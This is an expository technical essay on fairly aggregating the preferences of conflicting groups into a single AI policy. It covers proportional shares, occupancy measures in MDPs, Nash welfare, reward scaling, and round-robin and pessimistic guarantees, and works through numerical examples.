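# Proportionality and core guarantees for a single AI policy shared by conflicting groups

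## One policy for several groups, and why envy cannot judge it

Fair division is the study of how to share things among people who value them differently. The field first developed around private goods, which one person holds and the others do not. Its best-known standard is envy-freeness, which means that nobody would rather have what somebody else received. An AI system that serves many groups poses a different problem. The groups disagree about how the system should act, but the developer deploys one policy (a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation) for all of them.

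People disagree fairly widely about how a chatbot should reply. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to pick among replies to everyday prompts. In every country, preferences ranged widely between secular and traditional values, and between self-expression and security. The English replies of the 21 language models in the study were almost all secular and self-expressive, a combination that fitted only 41% of the human preference scores. In their example, a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms the user's faith, while others want a secular one about time and healing.

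OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports milder disagreement. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries ranked replies, and their rankings agreed roughly 80% of the time with a ranking derived from the company's own written rules for its models. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories, and the company conceded that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone. Criteria collected in the same study and reported in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) show why. For a prompt about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion rules out religious commentary unless the user asks for it and another calls for the relevant Islamic context, so one reply cannot satisfy both.

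Developers have alternatives to a single compromise reply. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, sort them into three types: covering the range of views people hold, following a perspective the user specifies, and giving each answer as often as the population would. Only the second type lets different groups get different behaviour, and even then somebody has to set the defaults and the limits on what a user may ask for. The other two are still shared policies, and it remains open whether they are fair to each group.

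### Envy between people who receive the same thing

Take n people and a set of goods. An allocation gives person i a bundle Aᵢ, and uᵢ(Aᵢ) is what the bundle is worth to i. The allocation is envy-free if

uᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(Aⱼ) for all i and j.

Ebadian, Freeman and Shah (2024), in *Harm Ratio*, single out two attractions of this test. A person with a complaint can point to somebody in particular, and nobody has to compare one person's utility with another's, since both sides of the comparison use i's own valuation. The test can also guarantee a minimum share. If values add up across goods and every good is allocated, the n bundles together are worth the whole to i, so a bundle that i likes at least as well as every other must be worth at least one n-th of the whole.

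Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2017), in *Fair Public Decision Making*, show why the envy test does not work for shared decisions, using the example of a couple going out to dinner. Alice loves Italian food and dislikes Indian, while Bob has the opposite tastes. If they go to an Italian restaurant, Bob has a poor evening, but changing places with Alice would not help him because he would get the same food. The choice of restaurant is a public decision, meaning that the outcome is the same for both, though they value it differently.

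When the common outcome c replaces both bundles, the condition becomes uᵢ(c) ≥ uᵢ(c), which holds for every c. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that envy is not well defined for public decisions, and Ebadian and colleagues conclude that it is vacuous. Either way, no shared outcome can fail the test, including the one Alice would choose if Bob had no say. The floor of one n-th also no longer follows, because its proof needed n bundles that add up to the whole, and n copies of one outcome don't.

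However, Ebadian and colleagues argue that by dropping envy, research on public decisions has lost sight of one kind of grievance, in which a person resents the weight given to somebody else's wishes. Their substitute, the individual harm ratio, starts from what envy means for private goods with additive values. If i envies j, then giving i j's bundle on top of i's own would more than double i's utility and hurt only j. This condition can be stated without bundles, so it also applies to public decisions. An outcome passes (a ratio of 1) if no alternative would more than double one person's utility while making at most one other person worse off. Similarly, *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (2018) describes the core, a guarantee to coalitions in proportion to their size, as envy-freeness across demographic groups.

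### Policies as points in a polytope

Applying any such standard to an AI system requires a model of what the groups are choosing. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a probability P(s,a,s′) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. For a chatbot, a state might be the conversation so far, including the user's latest message, and an action might be a reply. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s.

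Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, bring conflict into the model by giving each group its own reward function Rᵢ(s,a) and keeping states, actions and transitions common to all. Group i's return from a policy is its long-run average reward,

Jᵢ(π) = lim (1/T) · E[ Rᵢ(s₁,a₁) + … + Rᵢ(s_T,a_T) ] as T grows without bound.

A discounted version multiplies the reward at step t by (1−γ)γᵗ⁻¹, for a discount factor γ below 1, so that early steps count for more. Policy aggregation is the problem of choosing one collective policy from the MDP and the n reward functions. Group i prefers whichever policy gives it the higher return. The reward functions differ because the groups want different things, not because they are noisy estimates of one correct function.

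Policies are awkward to handle directly, because an action taken now can change every later state. The occupancy measure removes most of the awkwardness. It records how often, in the long run, the policy finds itself in state s and takes action a:

d(s,a) = lim (1/T) · Σₜ Pr(sₜ = s) · π(a|s), with t running from 1 to T.

A group's average reward is the reward at each state-action pair, weighted by the share of time the policy spends there. So the return is the dot product of occupancy and reward,

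Jᵢ(π) = Σ d(s,a) · Rᵢ(s,a), over all pairs (s,a).

All the dynamics now sit inside d, and each group's return is linear in it. The possible values of d are the solutions of a short list of linear conditions:

- d(s,a) ≥ 0 for every pair, and all the d(s,a) sum to 1;
- for every state s, Σₐ d(s,a) = Σ d(s′,a′) · P(s′,a′,s), with the right-hand sum over all pairs (s′,a′).

The last condition balances traffic: the time spent in a state equals the flow into it. (With discounting, the right-hand side becomes 1−γ times the probability of starting in s, plus γ times the inflow.) The solutions form a convex body with flat faces, the occupancy polytope. To get back from a point of the polytope to a policy, divide:

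π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σₐ d(s,a).

In a state that the policy never visits the denominator is zero, and Alamdari and colleagues let the policy choose uniformly there.

Because the set of occupancy measures is convex, the groups can always compromise between two policies by choosing a policy whose occupancy measure is the midpoint of theirs. If one policy gives a group a return of 6 and the other gives it 0, the midpoint policy gives it exactly 3. This policy is generally different from the one obtained by averaging the action probabilities. Suppose one policy spends 10% of its time in state s and always takes action a there, while another spends 30% of its time in s and always takes b. The midpoint has occupancy 0.05 for a and 0.15 for b, so its policy takes a in s with probability one quarter, whereas averaging the action probabilities would give one half.

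### When a state is an issue

The public decision problem of Conitzer and colleagues is a fair division model of several shared choices made together. There are m issues, each with its own list of alternatives. An outcome selects one alternative per issue, and a person's utility is the sum of their utilities over the issues. Alice and Bob can now compromise across issues by eating Italian and seeing the film Bob wants. Private goods are a special case in which each good is an issue with one alternative per person, worth something only to the person who gets the good. Anything impossible for private goods is therefore also impossible for public decisions.

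An MDP becomes a problem of this kind when the reply has no effect on which state comes next. Each state then has the same long-run frequency μ(s) under every policy, so d(s,a) = μ(s)·π(a|s), and group i's return is the sum over states of μ(s)·Σₐ π(a|s)·Rᵢ(s,a). Each state is an issue, and each action is an alternative with utility μ(s)·Rᵢ(s,a) to group i. However, Conitzer and colleagues mostly study deterministic choices, whereas a policy may randomise, which lets groups share even a single issue.

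This picture fits separate users sending unrelated requests reasonably well, but it doesn't fit conversations. Suppose the reply to a user's first message can either close the exchange, after which the next user's first message arrives, or invite a follow-up question, which the user then always asks. If the policy invites follow-ups with probability p, they make up p/(1+p) of all messages, which is none at p = 0, a third at p = ½ and half at p = 1. A group that gave up control of the first reply in return for control of the follow-up may find that the follow-up never happens. A group also can't tell what its favourite first reply is worth without knowing how the policy will handle the follow-up, so dividing issues among groups, or letting them take turns, no longer has a clear meaning. Conitzer and colleagues assume independent issues and leave dependence to future work. Returns are still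 linear and the polytope is still convex when issues are dependent, so guarantees that rely only on those two facts carry over.

### Six requests, three groups

A small example with independent issues shows most of what can go wrong. Three equal-sized groups share a chatbot that receives six types of request equally often and can give reply X or Y to each. Groups 1 and 2 always want X. Group 3 always wants Y but cares much more about some types of request than others.

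| Request type | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of X to group 1 (Y is worth 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Value of X to group 2 (Y is worth 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Value of Y to group 3 (X is worth 0) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 18 |

The figures here are totals over one round of six requests, which are easier to read than averages per request and six times as large. The policy that always replies X gives the groups 6, 6 and 0. No group envies another. Group 3 gets nothing on any request, but it would still get nothing if it changed places with group 1.

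The individual harm ratio doesn't detect this problem either, at least if each group counts as one person. Group 3 would have to name an alternative that hurts only one other group, but every step towards Y hurts both groups 1 and 2, because they have the same tastes. Ebadian and colleagues also define a version for coalitions, in which the required improvement factor is no longer two but the combined size of both coalitions divided by the size of the complaining one. When group 3 complains against groups 1 and 2 together, the factor is three. Always replying Y takes group 3 from 0 to 18, so the complaint succeeds.

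Ordinary training would also produce roughly the policy of always replying X. Developers commonly collect comparisons between replies, fit one reward model to all the comparisons, and train the chatbot to score well on it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this procedure is already a voting rule when annotators truly disagree. In the idealised case, the fitted reward ranks replies by their Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers the reply to a random alternative.

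Suppose each group supplies a third of the annotators, and all of them choose their own group's reply. Then two thirds of the comparisons favour X on every request, so the fitted reward of X always exceeds that of Y by ln 2, about 0.69. Training multiplies the odds of X by 2^β, where β measures how strongly training pushes on the reward. If the odds start even, the policy gives X two thirds of the time when β = 1 and 32 times in 33 when β = 5. Group 3 cares five times as much about request 1 as about request 6, but this does not affect the result because each comparison records only which reply an annotator prefers, not how strongly.

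### Why not add up the rewards?

The obvious way to account for strength of preference is to add the groups' reward functions together and find the best policy for the sum. In the example, this means comparing group 3's value for Y with 2, the joint value of X to groups 1 and 2. The best policy picks Y on requests 1 to 3 and X on request 6, while X and Y tie on requests 4 and 5. This result depends on the unit in which group 3's values happen to be expressed, even though it looks like a sensible compromise.

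| Group 3's values | Request by request | The sum picks Y on |
|---|---|---|
| doubled | 10, 8, 8, 4, 4, 2 | 1 to 5 (tie on 6) |
| as above | 5, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1 | 1 to 3 (tie on 4 and 5) |
| halved | 2.5, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0.5 | 1 (tie on 2 and 3) |
| divided by 3, so that the total is 6 | 1.67, 1.33, 1.33, 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 | none |

Group 3 ranks all policies in the same order in every row. Alamdari and colleagues object to summing mainly because doubling one group's reward function can change the collective policy, even though an observer who infers reward functions from behaviour cannot tell apart two functions that differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant shift.

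Knowing a group's values up to scale and shift is the favourable case. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what unlimited data of different kinds would reveal about a reward function. Optimal behaviour alone shows only which actions are best. Group 3's best policy is always Y, and it would still be always Y if the group valued all six requests at 1, so watching the group act on its own would never show that request 1 matters most to it. To learn that, one has to offer the group gambles. Group 3 should be indifferent between surely losing request 6 and a 20% chance of losing request 1, since it loses 1 on average either way. The paper proves that preferences over all such gambles determine the return up to a positive scale factor and a shift, and no further.

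The objection to summing returns applies to the scale ambiguity but not to the shift ambiguity. A shift changes a group's return by the same amount under every policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that potential shaping, a well-known family of changes to a reward function, has this effect. A separate constant for each group therefore adds the same number to every policy's total and does not change which policy is best. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) states the general rule that a sum needs a common unit across people but not a common zero.

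Skalse and colleagues find that noisy choices can supply the scale if people err more often when two options are close and do so according to a known formula. How often someone picks the better option then depends on the gap in return multiplied by a number for how reliably that person chooses. The formula has to specify that number's value, because doubling a group's returns and halving its reliability leaves all the frequencies the same. Assuming equal reliability for everyone produces a common unit, but it treats hesitant people as people who care less.

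A defender of sums can reasonably answer that somebody should choose a unit and state the choice. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that many of the best-known ways of aggregating preferences over gambles, including John Harsanyi's, are sums that differ only in an implicit choice of unit. But the same preferences support several such units, each with its own equally valid sum, so the preferences cannot settle the choice. The natural candidate, which rescales every group's return to run from its worst possible value to its best over the same range, does badly here. In the last row of the table, which uses this rescaling, maximizing the sum again means choosing X on every request, and group 3 again gets zero.

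If the groups' utilities share neither a unit nor a zero point, no rule that treats people alike can both follow unanimous preferences and rank two outcomes without regard to how people value the others. Shilov and colleagues set out this classical result. Measuring gains from a fixed benchmark outcome avoids the problem and leads to Nash welfare, which multiplies gains instead of adding them. In a game from *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026), rescaling one player's utility changes a performance measure based on the sum but not the one based on the product. Alamdari and colleagues ignore magnitudes and use the volume of policies that each group likes less than the chosen one. The oldest method, simpler than either, compares a group's return with what that group would get if it alone chose the policy, so that its unit cancels.

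## The proportional share

A group that chose the policy alone would pick the one with the highest return for itself. Its proportional share is one n-th of that return, where n is the number of groups:

Propᵢ = (1/n) · max Jᵢ(π), taken over all policies π.

A policy is proportional if every group's return is at least its share. The idea goes back to Hugo Steinhaus's work on dividing cakes in the 1940s. Conitzer and colleagues define a person's share issue by issue, by adding up the most that the person could get from each issue and dividing by n, the number of people. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* instead divides the most that the person could get from any feasible outcome by n. The two definitions are equivalent when the issues are independent. In a general MDP only the second makes sense, since the best first reply may rule out the best follow-up.

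Changing the unit of a group's rewards does not affect this comparison, but moving the zero point does. Adding 1 to every reward raises the return by 1 and the share by only 1/n, which makes the test easier to pass. The definition therefore requires returns of at least zero, where zero means getting nothing. Negative rewards need separate treatment, because *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues, 2021) shows that with negative values even a weakened form of the share can be impossible to achieve for two people.

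### Averaging the groups' favourite policies

A policy that may randomise can always meet every share at once. Let dⱼ be the occupancy measure of group j's best policy, and write Jᵢ(dⱼ) for group i's return from it. Take the average d̄ = (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n. The occupancy polytope is convex, so d̄ lies in it, and returns are linear in occupancy, so

Jᵢ(d̄) = (1/n) · [Jᵢ(d₁) + … + Jᵢ(dₙ)] ≥ (1/n) · Jᵢ(dᵢ) = Propᵢ.

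The inequality holds because the omitted terms, which come from the other groups' favourites, are nonnegative. Finding d̄ requires solving n ordinary planning problems, one per group, and adding the results.

Dividing d̄ through, as in the recovery formula of Alamdari and colleagues, gives the policy

π̄(a|s) = Σⱼ dⱼ(s)·πⱼ(a|s) / Σⱼ dⱼ(s),

where dⱼ(s) is the fraction of time that group j's favourite policy spends in state s. So a group's wishes count in a state in proportion to how often its own favourite policy would bring the system there. Averaging the action probabilities state by state would instead count all groups equally everywhere. That breaks the proof because, as *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) points out, returns are generally not linear in the action probabilities.

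Because of this difference, a group can lose most of its share. Suppose two groups share a chatbot that teaches lessons of three messages each. A lesson is worth 1 to group 1 if all three messages use teaching method X, and 0 otherwise. Group 2 values method Y in the same way. Each group's share is 1/2. A policy that averages action probabilities chooses X or Y with equal probability before every message, so each group gets its kind of lesson only one time in eight. A policy with the averaged occupancy measure makes this random choice only before the first message. If that message uses method X, the conversation is in a state that group 2's favourite policy never reaches, so the policy follows group 1's favourite for the rest of the lesson. Each group therefore gets its kind of lesson half the time.

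For discounted returns, every point of the polytope comes from a policy, a textbook result that *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) restates. For long-run averages, the last step, recovering a policy, can fail if the system can get stuck. For example, suppose there are two states, each with the actions "stay" and "move", and group 1 wants to be in the first state for ever and group 2 in the second. Each group's preferred policy stays in that group's state once it arrives, so the recovered policy always stays, and the group that prefers the starting state gets everything. Letting the policy move with the same small probability from either state brings each group as close to half as one likes. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) avoids the problem by working in a setting where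 the long-run returns of a stationary policy don't depend on the starting state.

Averaging favourites can also be wasteful. Say two groups each get 1 from their own favourite reply and 0 from the other's, and a third reply is worth 0.8 to both. Averaging gives each group 0.5 and never uses the third reply. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, don't regard this as a defect. They study the single-state case and require the policy's probability to split into n equal parts, each assigned only to one agent's favourite actions. Such a policy gives every agent at least 1/n of its maximum return, but they value it for the equal say it gives each agent. In their example, one child always gets the second-best seat in the car while another alternates between the front and the worst seat. Judged by outcomes, this may be acceptable, although only one child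 ever sits in front. Their argument has some force for car seats and votes. For everyday chatbot replies, getting 0.8 every time seems better than a coin toss between 1 and 0, and the proportional share permits it.

### When the policy may not randomise

Some applications need a policy that always does the same thing in the same state. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs (Technical Report)* (2019) therefore separates the question of whether any policy can reach a given list of returns from the question of whether a deterministic policy without memory can. The answers differ for proportional shares. If Alice and Bob must choose one restaurant, each has a share of one half, but either choice leaves one of them with zero. So a deterministic policy without memory cannot guarantee everyone even a small fraction of their share.

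Conitzer and colleagues therefore relax the requirement. An outcome c is proportional up to one issue if each person i could reach the full share by changing the decision on a single issue t:

uᵢ(c) − uᵢᵗ(c) + max uᵢᵗ(a) ≥ Propᵢ for some issue t,

where uᵢᵗ is i's utility from issue t and the maximum runs over the alternatives for that issue.

In the example of six requests and three groups, the best possible returns are 6, 6 and 18, so the proportional shares are 2, 2 and 6. Always replying X gives group 3 nothing. Changing the reply to request 1, which group 3 values most, would bring its return to only 5, so the policy fails even proportionality up to one issue. A policy that replies Y to request 6 alone passes, although group 3 gets only 1 out of a possible 18, because also changing the reply to request 1 would bring its return to exactly 6.

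When there are no more issues than groups, every outcome satisfies the relaxation. A group's most valuable issue is worth at least the average of its top n, and in this case that average is at least its whole proportional share. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* therefore considers the guarantee reasonable only when issues outnumber groups. The guarantee also assumes that issues are independent, so it does not carry over to conversations.

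### Maximising the product of returns

Taking turns would achieve proportionality up to one issue, but it can leave everybody worse off than necessary. Conitzer and colleagues prove that maximum Nash welfare, which selects the outcome with the largest product of utilities, meets the guarantee and is also Pareto optimal. If no outcome gives everyone positive utility, the rule first maximises the number of people with positive utility, and then the product of their utilities. The result is Pareto optimal because an outcome that helped someone and hurt nobody would have a larger product or give another person positive utility.

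We prove the other half by contradiction. Suppose c maximises the product but person i falls short of their proportional share, even up to one issue. A counting argument shows that i gets some utility from c. Rescaling anyone's utility multiplies all the products by the same number, so we can choose units in which i's share is 1 and everyone else gets 1 from c.

Now compare gains with losses. Deciding every issue would take i from uᵢ(c), which is below 1, up to n, a gain of more than n−1. The other n−1 people have only n−1 to lose between them. So there is at least one issue on which i's gain exceeds δ, the total that the others now get from it. Hand that issue to i. Since i fails the test, i still has less than 1 after the change, but more than uᵢ(c) + δ. The product of the others' utilities was 1 and is now at least 1−δ, the worst case being that a single person bears the whole loss. The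 new product is therefore larger than

(uᵢ(c) + δ)(1 − δ) = uᵢ(c) + δ(1 − uᵢ(c) − δ) ≥ uᵢ(c),

and uᵢ(c) was the old product, so c did not maximise it after all.

Among deterministic policies for the six requests, the product of the returns is largest when the policy replies Y to requests 1 and 2 and X to the rest (requests 2 and 3 are interchangeable). The returns are then 4, 4 and 9, and their product is 144. Everyone gets the full share here.

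Conitzer and colleagues show that randomising secures the full share in general by replacing each issue with K copies, each worth 1/K as much. The maximum Nash welfare outcome of the enlarged problem is proportional up to one issue, so any shortfall is now at most 1/K of the value of an original issue. This shortfall vanishes as K grows. The probability of each alternative is the fraction of copies on which the outcome selects it.

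Replication needs separate issues, but convexity gives the same result for any MDP in which every point of the polytope comes from a policy. Let d* maximise the product over the occupancy polytope. A small step from d* towards group i's favourite dᵢ changes the logarithm of the product at the rate

J₁(dᵢ)/J₁(d*) + … + Jₙ(dᵢ)/Jₙ(d*) − n,

which cannot be positive at a maximum. No term of the sum is negative, so group i's own term is at most n, and Jᵢ(d*) is at least Jᵢ(dᵢ)/n, its share. Randomising also makes the computation easier. Finding the best deterministic outcome is NP-hard, whereas a convex program finds the best randomised one, as *Markets for Public Decision-making* (2018) notes for public decisions.

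### A fair lottery and a single draw

Alice and Bob can toss a coin to choose the restaurant. Each then expects half of the maximum, but one of them will still have a poor evening. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the lottery is fair but its outcome may not be.

How much this matters depends on how often the draw takes place. In the six-request example, the averaging construction replies X with probability two thirds to every request, which gives expected returns of 4, 4 and 6. Drawing one of the three groups at the outset and always following its favourite policy would give the same expected returns, but group 3 would have a two-in-three chance of never getting anything. With a fresh draw for every request, group 3 has a 9% chance of getting nothing in a single round of six. Its average return per round has an expected value of 6, with a standard deviation of about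 0.4 over 100 rounds and about 0.04 over 10,000.

Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, use this difference to decide when mixing outcomes is appropriate. For frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as dividing broadcasting time between languages, a mixture gives each option a share of the time, and they consider this fair. For rare, high-stakes decisions, they treat randomisation as a second best. A deployed chatbot mostly resembles the broadcaster, but its outcomes average out across a group, not for each person. Someone who asks one important question gets one draw, and it is little comfort that others with the same values got better answers.

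One response is to seek fairness both before and after the draw. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness in Committee Voting* (2023) does this for committee elections. Its randomised algorithms achieve several levels of fairness in expectation, and every committee they may select meets existing standards of representation. But the two aims can conflict. *Share-Based Fairness for Arbitrary Entitlements* (2024) describes private goods to which some people have larger entitlements than others. If there are as many of the most entitled people as there are goods, a guarantee about the realised outcome can require that each of them always receives one. Everyone else then gets nothing, even in expectation, though their proportional shares are positive.

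A fixed rule can also share decisions among groups without a lottery if the cases it decides are varied enough. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) study rules that score items using fixed weights on their features, then rank them by score. If a type of voter makes up a fraction α of the population, the ranking should agree with that type on at least a fraction α of all pairs of items. An ordinary average of the voters' weights can fail this requirement completely. When a majority and a minority have exactly opposite weights, the majority wins every pair.

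Their alternative, the angular mean, is the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to the voters' own directions. They prove that its angle to a voter type with share α is never more than (1−α)·180°. If the items are equally likely to point in any direction, two rules at an angle of θ degrees agree on a fraction 1 − θ/180 of pairs, so the angular mean agrees with each type on at least a fraction α of pairs in the long run. No fixed rule of this kind can guarantee this within a single batch, because opposed voters disagree on every pair when the items lie almost on a line. The shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size.

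### Two groups with a third of what they want

The main weakness of the proportional share shows up when groups have similar tastes. One policy, for instance, replies X only to requests 5 and 6, which are worth 2 and 1 to group 3, and Y to the other four. It appears below next to the other policies for the same example.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Meets shares of 2, 2 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
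| Always X | 6 | 6 | 0 | no |
| Y on request 6 only | 5 | 5 | 1 | no, but up to one issue |
| Average of the three favourites | 4 | 4 | 6 | yes |
| Y on requests 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 | yes |
| Fair coin on every request | 3 | 3 | 9 | yes |
| X on requests 5 and 6 only | 2 | 2 | 15 | yes |

The last policy is Pareto optimal. Groups 1 and 2 can gain only from more replies of X, which would make group 3 worse off, and group 3 already loses as little as it can with two replies of X. Yet two thirds of the population get a third of what they want, while the remaining third gets five sixths. Each reply of X counts towards the shares of both group 1 and group 2, so protecting both groups takes no more replies of X than protecting one.

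*Markets for Public Decision-making* observes that when every issue has two alternatives, deciding each one by a fair coin toss gives everybody at least half of their maximum. This is more than the proportional share with three groups and five times the share with ten, even though the toss doesn't depend on what anybody wants. In general, choosing uniformly at random among k alternatives gives everybody at least 1/k of their maximum, which is enough to meet the proportional share when there are at least k groups. This has no practical value for open-ended text, because almost all possible strings are gibberish, but it does apply to a choice between a few styles of reply.

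Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin describe the same disregard for group size in a setting where people either like or dislike each outcome. The egalitarian rule, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on, gives everyone the individual share. But it treats a unanimous group exactly like one person, so if two people have identical preferences, one of them could abstain without changing the result. They propose a stronger standard called unanimous fair share. If 10% of people have identical preferences, for example, they should like the outcome at least 10% of the time. Applied to the six requests, this standard would entitle groups 1 and 2 to two thirds of 6, which is 4, and the average of the three favourites gives them exactly 4.

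The equal-say requirement of Caiata and colleagues also makes the number of agents who want each action matter again. In one of their examples, two agents want one action and a third wants another. Choosing each action half the time gives everyone more than a third of the maximum, but the two agents who agree are each due a third of the probability, and their action gets only half. The requirement is met only when their action gets two thirds of the probability and the other action gets one third.

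### What counts as a group

If every group gets an equal share, the outcome depends on how people are divided into groups. The population and its wishes are the same in every row below.

| Groups on the list | Share of groups 1 and 2 | Share of group 3 | Returns from averaging favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 merged, 3 | 3 | 9 | 3, 3, 9 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 6 | 4, 4, 6 |
| 1, 2, and 3 split in two | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3, 3, 9 |

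If groups 1 and 2 register as one, their guaranteed minimum rises from 2 to 3, and the policy that gives them 2 is no longer acceptable. But merging also leaves them with one vote instead of two in the averaging construction, which then gives them 3 instead of 4. If group 3 splits in two, it lowers everyone's guarantee, including its own, but the construction gives it 9 instead of 6. A faction therefore has a reason to register as many groups if it expects the developer to average favourites, and as few if it expects only the guaranteed minimum.

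Weighting groups by population removes part of the problem. If group i makes up a fraction αᵢ of the people, the same proof works with αᵢ in place of 1/n in both the share and the average. Baharav and colleagues define their entitlements this way. In the example, the average of favourites then gives 4, 4 and 6 however the groups are split or merged. The guarantee still depends on the list of groups, because half of group 3 has half the weight and so half the entitlement.

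At the extreme, every person is a group of one. Baharav and colleagues test their rules in this case on the preferences of 137 people about moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, 404 people about kidney allocation and 19 people about food donations. On the original data, where people largely agree, all the rules pass easily. When they keep only the two features that divide people most, the ordinary average of weights gives the worst-off person 0.4 times the entitlement on the driving dilemmas and 0.3 times on kidneys. The angular mean clearly passes, with 1.9 and 3.3 times. But the entitlement on the driving dilemmas is only one part in 137, so 1.9 times that means the worst-off person agrees with the ranking on about 1.4% of pairs, compared with half for a ranking drawn at random.

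So the guarantee is meaningful only for a fairly short list of large groups, and somebody has to choose them. Nationality would not work, because a group in this theory has a single reward function, and Zhang and colleagues found that people differ widely within each of the five countries they surveyed. Grouping people by their actual preferences fits the theory better, and it would let groups 1 and 2 count as one bloc with two thirds of the weight. But if group 2 came to prefer Y on request 6, the two groups would no longer be unanimous, and each could claim only one third, even though they still agreed on five of the six requests.

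## The round-robin share and the pessimistic share

A deterministic policy cannot always give every group its proportional share, and proportionality up to one issue permits a policy that leaves group 3 with 1 out of a possible 18. Conitzer and colleagues therefore define two further guarantees based on the idea of taking turns, the round-robin share and the pessimistic share. Neither exceeds the proportional share, but a group must receive the full amount, with no allowance for an issue that it might have won.

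### Taking turns over issues

The groups take turns in a fixed order. On its turn, a group picks any remaining issue and chooses its favourite alternative, which settles that issue for everyone. After the last group's turn, the first group goes again, and the cycle repeats until no issue remains. With m issues and n groups, every group gets at least p turns, where p is m/n rounded down.

To see what a group can count on, take the one that goes last. Write v(1) ≥ v(2) ≥ … ≥ v(m) for the value of its favourite alternative on each issue, sorted from highest to lowest. Before its first turn, the others have settled n−1 issues. At least one of its n best issues is therefore still open, and its pick is worth at least v(n). Before its second turn, the groups have settled 2n−1 issues between them, so its pick is worth at least v(2n). The same reasoning covers all p turns. In the worst case the other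 groups' decisions are worth nothing to it, which leaves every n-th entry in the list:

RRSᵢ = v(n) + v(2n) + … + v(pn).

This is the round-robin share. The pessimistic share also lets the group decide p issues, but assumes that they are the p issues it values least:

PPSᵢ = v(m−p+1) + … + v(m).

In the example of six requests, each of the three groups gets two turns. Group 3's list is 5, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1. Its proportional share is 6, its round-robin share is 5 (the third entry plus the sixth), and its pessimistic share is 3 (the sum of the last two). For groups 1 and 2, who value every request at 1, all three shares are 2.

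Suppose the order is 1, 2, 3. Groups 1 and 2 don't mind which requests they settle. If they take requests 1 and 2, and then 4 and 5, group 3 gets requests 3 and 6, for a return of exactly 5. If they start from the bottom of group 3's list instead, group 3 gets requests 1 and 2, worth 9. Either way, groups 1 and 2 get 4 each, twice their share, because each also benefits from the other's turns, and this benefit is not counted in the definition of the share.

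Group 3 would be guaranteed more if it went earlier. In first place, it could count on the first and fourth entries of its list, worth 7, and in second place on the second and fifth, worth 6. The guarantees for the three places use each entry exactly once, so they add up to 18 and average 6, the proportional share. The average equals the proportional share for any list, so drawing the order by lot gives every group at least its proportional share in expectation. The round-robin share is what a group is guaranteed if it draws last place.

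### From the proportional share down to the pessimistic share

The maximin share, a well-known standard for private goods, lies between the proportional and round-robin shares. It is the most that a group can guarantee itself if it divides the issues into n bundles, an adversary hands it one of them, and it decides the issues in that bundle. Group 3 can make the bundles {1, 6}, {2, 4} and {3, 5}, each worth 6, so its maximin share equals its proportional share. With two groups and three issues worth 1 each, one bundle has at most one issue, so the maximin share is 1, below the proportional share of 1.5.

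According to Conitzer and colleagues, a policy that meets everyone's proportional share also meets everyone's maximin share, which implies the round-robin share, which in turn implies the pessimistic share. The first step holds because the worst of n bundles is worth no more than the average. The second holds because we can cut the sorted list into blocks of n and put one issue from each block into each bundle. Every bundle then contains an issue worth at least v(n), another worth at least v(2n), and so on, so the worst bundle is worth at least the round-robin share. The last step holds because the round-robin share is the sum of p entries in the list, while the pessimistic share is the sum of the p lowest.

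The example has a policy for each level:

| Policy | Returns | Proportional (2, 2, 6) | Round-robin (2, 2, 5) | Pessimistic (2, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y on requests 1 and 2 | 4, 4, 9 | yes | yes | yes |
| Y on request 1 only | 5, 5, 5 | no | yes | yes |
| Y on request 2 only | 5, 5, 4 | no | no | yes |
| Y on request 4 only | 5, 5, 2 | no | no | no |

All four policies are proportional up to one issue, so that test doesn't distinguish between them.

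The maximin share would be the more generous guarantee, but it is not always achievable. *Fair Shares* (2022) cites a 2018 proof by Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang that some sets of private goods cannot be divided so that everyone gets this much, even when values are additive. The same is true of public decisions, since they include private goods as a special case. For private goods, *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations* (2025) notes that some constant fraction of the maximin share is always possible. Taking turns always gives everyone their full round-robin share.

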